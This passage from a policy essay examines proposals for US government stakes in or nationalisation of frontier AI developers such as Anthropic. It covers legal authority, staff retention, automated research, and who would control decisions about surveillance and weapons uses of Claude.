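Congress would have to authorise the purchase of either company against its owners' wishes and provide the money. The *Youngstown* ruling of 1952 makes it very unlikely that a president could take either company without that authorisation, and the Constitution does not let a president spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

Senator Sanders' tax would also need a statute, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Shareholders would almost certainly sue, arguing that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax. A court would then have to decide whether Congress's power to tax extends that far.

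Ackerman's plan has the weakest legal basis, since even Congress cannot ordinarily take property without compensation. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make a developer accept its orders but no longer allows seizure. Ackerman objects to AI becoming embedded in the security state, but using the Act would strengthen that connection, at least until a government he trusted took office.

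The 5% stake would probably require an act of Congress, according to Artvoice. The administration may try to proceed without one. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that it acquired its existing stakes without congressional approval, whereas Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues. Mint adds that analysts consider the legal authority for some of the administration's deals untested.

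The Intel deal shows how a government stake can follow political pressure. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign, and later that month he announced that the government would take 10% of the company. An AI developer that needs export licences could easily be in the same position, where it might formally consent to a stake but would hardly feel free to refuse.

Trump told CNBC in November that he would have loved a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading. A stake in an AI developer would raise the same problem. If Anthropic had been a listed company on 12 June, officials would have known before other investors that the government was about to force the company's best models offline.

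### What the state would get for its money

Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* lists about 5,000 employees at Anthropic, so the company's December price comes to more than $300 million per employee. Much of that value depends on the employees, who could leave if the state took ownership.

The weights would be the easiest part of an AI lab for a government to seize, because they are files, but they lose their value quickly. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard expects that within a year hobbyists might be running at home a better model than the seized one.

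Computing power would be harder to acquire. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and others, so a takeover would give the government only the rental contracts for those machines. The government could also try to seize data centres. By jhallard's estimate, a laboratory could put one to use within weeks if it had people who knew how to run it. Redirecting orders for new chips would take months or years.

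The state would also get datasets and training software, but methods designed for one company's models may not work on another's. Much of the most valuable knowledge is also unwritten, so officials with all the files would still lack the judgement of the people who made them. According to the essay, researchers often get excellent results they cannot explain, or spend weeks finding out why an ordinary training run went wrong.

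Many of those people could afford to leave. A surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they care more about the purpose of the work than about earning another million. In the essay's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. Staff stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Then a few senior people resign, probably starting with alignment researchers, who feel most strongly about it. Customers and investors leave too, and the state ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

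If that is right, a takeover meant to make AI safer could begin by driving away the people who know most about safety. The August plan would increase that risk, because it would cut pay to civil service levels and invite dissatisfied employees to go elsewhere. Sanders and Schneier could answer that researchers would have fewer places to go if investors had stopped funding AI, but Google could still pay them from its other profits.

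The decline jhallard describes is a thought experiment about one unwilling company. Fewer employees might resign if they thought the purchase was fair, and buying every American developer at once would leave employees fewer other American employers in the field. Some military work, jhallard accepts, needs reliability more than the newest model. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly, as Senator Sanders does, might welcome a state laboratory that fell behind. Foreign competition would be the difficulty, since jhallard put the American lead over China at only about seven months in early 2026.

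### Researchers who cannot walk out

Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, has replied that automated researchers could replace the employees who leave. In the essay, jhallard concedes much of this. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its research, and jhallard does not know whether the last 50 employees will prove impossible to replace. Government pressure may break a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A company that depends on 15 executives supervising automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and the government has decades of experience in managing those. jhallard suggests that the likeliest long-term outcome may be that the government waits until companies reach that stage.

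Automation would make a government takeover more practical, but it would also remove the people most likely to object. Employees told to remove a safeguard from a model can argue, delay, resign or speak to a journalist. Automated researchers would probably do none of this unless trained to, and the new owner would control their training. Forethought warned in 2025 that obedient AI could remove the same check in armies and government offices.

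If the state took over a developer now, it might lose the staff who make the company valuable. If it took over later, it could keep the company running, but an official who gave a bad order would meet much less resistance.

### Who would decide what Claude refuses?

Ownership determines who makes safety choices, but under public ownership someone would still have to decide whether Claude may help with mass surveillance of Americans or control a weapon without human involvement. The state's share of that decision would depend on which proposal Congress adopted.

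If the government held a small, non-voting stake, the company would still make the safety choices. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) recommends this kind of arrangement. A separate fund would hold the shares, the government would have no special power over models' outputs, and safety rules would come from general laws. Kalash argues that without such barriers, a government cannot credibly be a shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at the same time.

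Even a passive stake could affect how the government behaves. Suppose it held 5% of Anthropic, worth $83 billion, and was considering a contractor ban that would halve the share price. The ban would cost the public more than $41 billion, so officials might hesitate to punish the company, and for the same reason they might hesitate to take an unsafe model off the market.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for governments to hold golden shares, which carry a veto when public safety is at risk. Such a veto could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model but could not make the developer remove a limit, so it would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Under Senator Sanders' bill, the commissioners would have half the votes and could press for changes as well as block them. The bill would require them to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and a large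 military contract might improve solvency but reduce public safety.

Full ownership would change the most. Suppose Congress had bought Anthropic in 2025 and made it a federal agency, and in February 2026 the defence secretary had asked the agency to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, including the two that Anthropic actually refused.

The head of the agency could object, but the president could easily overrule the objection unless Congress had given the agency real independence and the courts had upheld it. The right of officials to refuse clearly illegal orders would be little help, because the dispute was about lawful uses. An engineer who thought a lawful use was wrong could resign, but the agency could ask someone else to do the work.

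Public ownership would not change surveillance law, so officials could still buy much of Americans' data without a warrant. Amodei's contract limit covered that gap in the law, but a state owner would have no supplier's contract to honour, so the gap would reopen unless Congress closed it. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. The laws of war would still apply, but they do not require a human to approve every attack.

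Courts would see much less. Anthropic could sue because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and losses to prove, and its case put officials' memos on the public record. An agency could not realistically sue the president over an order to change its own product. People under surveillance could try to sue, but they would first have to show that the surveillance had affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would.

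Congress could see more. Its committees could question the agency's head, obtain classified briefings and cut the agency's budget. Journalists could request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover private companies. But the agency could withhold anything classified, which would probably include most of the information about these two uses.

### The case for a public owner

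The best argument for public ownership starts with the fact that Anthropic's refusal provided little protection. Anthropic could not check whether the military kept to the company's two limits, and when it refused to drop them, OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours. As long as several companies compete for military contracts, officials can look for the one with the weakest limits. Nobody elected Amodei, and another chief executive might have given in to protect the share price.

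A well-designed public agency could do better on each of these points. Congress could put both limits in the agency's founding law, so that neither a defence secretary nor an executive could negotiate them away. Inspectors could read the logs that Anthropic never saw. If the state owned every frontier developer, no rival could undercut the agency by offering looser terms. The agency would not need to please investors, and voters who disliked its choices could elect a Congress that changed them.

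Most of the benefits come from the law rather than from ownership, though the argument is a serious one. Congress could forbid the military to use any company's model for mass surveillance, and could require every supplier to keep logs for independent inspectors. Such a law would stop the Pentagon from looking for a supplier with weaker limits, and the government would not have to buy any company. Public ownership adds most where the danger is a company's own use of its models, which a law on military purchases would not cover.

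### The case for keeping the owner outside the state

The opposing argument is that public ownership would combine the organisation that wants to use the model with the one that can refuse. The Pentagon could still buy AI after the refusal in February, but the public learned from the refusal that officials wanted every restriction lifted. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon had tightened the surveillance clause in their agreement. If both sides had been parts of the same government, they might have settled the disagreement in secret.

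Public ownership would also reduce outsiders' power, because states generally cannot regulate or sue a federal agency without Congress's permission. If the federal government had owned OpenAI in July, California probably could not have sued over the attack on Hugging Face, and the fines under its new AI law would not have applied. The federal government would have been investigating its own laboratory. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, but that its stakes in companies give it a personal interest in the teams.

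Defenders of public ownership could reply that governments sometimes check themselves. Inspectors general publish embarrassing reports, civil servants are legally protected when they report wrongdoing, and courts regularly rule against departments. But these checks work best on conduct that breaks a rule, and Anthropic's two exceptions covered conduct that no clear rule prohibited. Until Congress passes such rules, a supplier that is free to refuse can limit this conduct in a way that an inspector general cannot.

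The order of events therefore matters. If Congress first restricted surveillance that uses purchased data, set conditions for autonomous weapons and gave outsiders a way to enforce both, a later takeover would remove much less protection. If Congress bought the companies first and set the rules later, the executive branch would control the models in the meantime and have little reason to ask for limits on itself.
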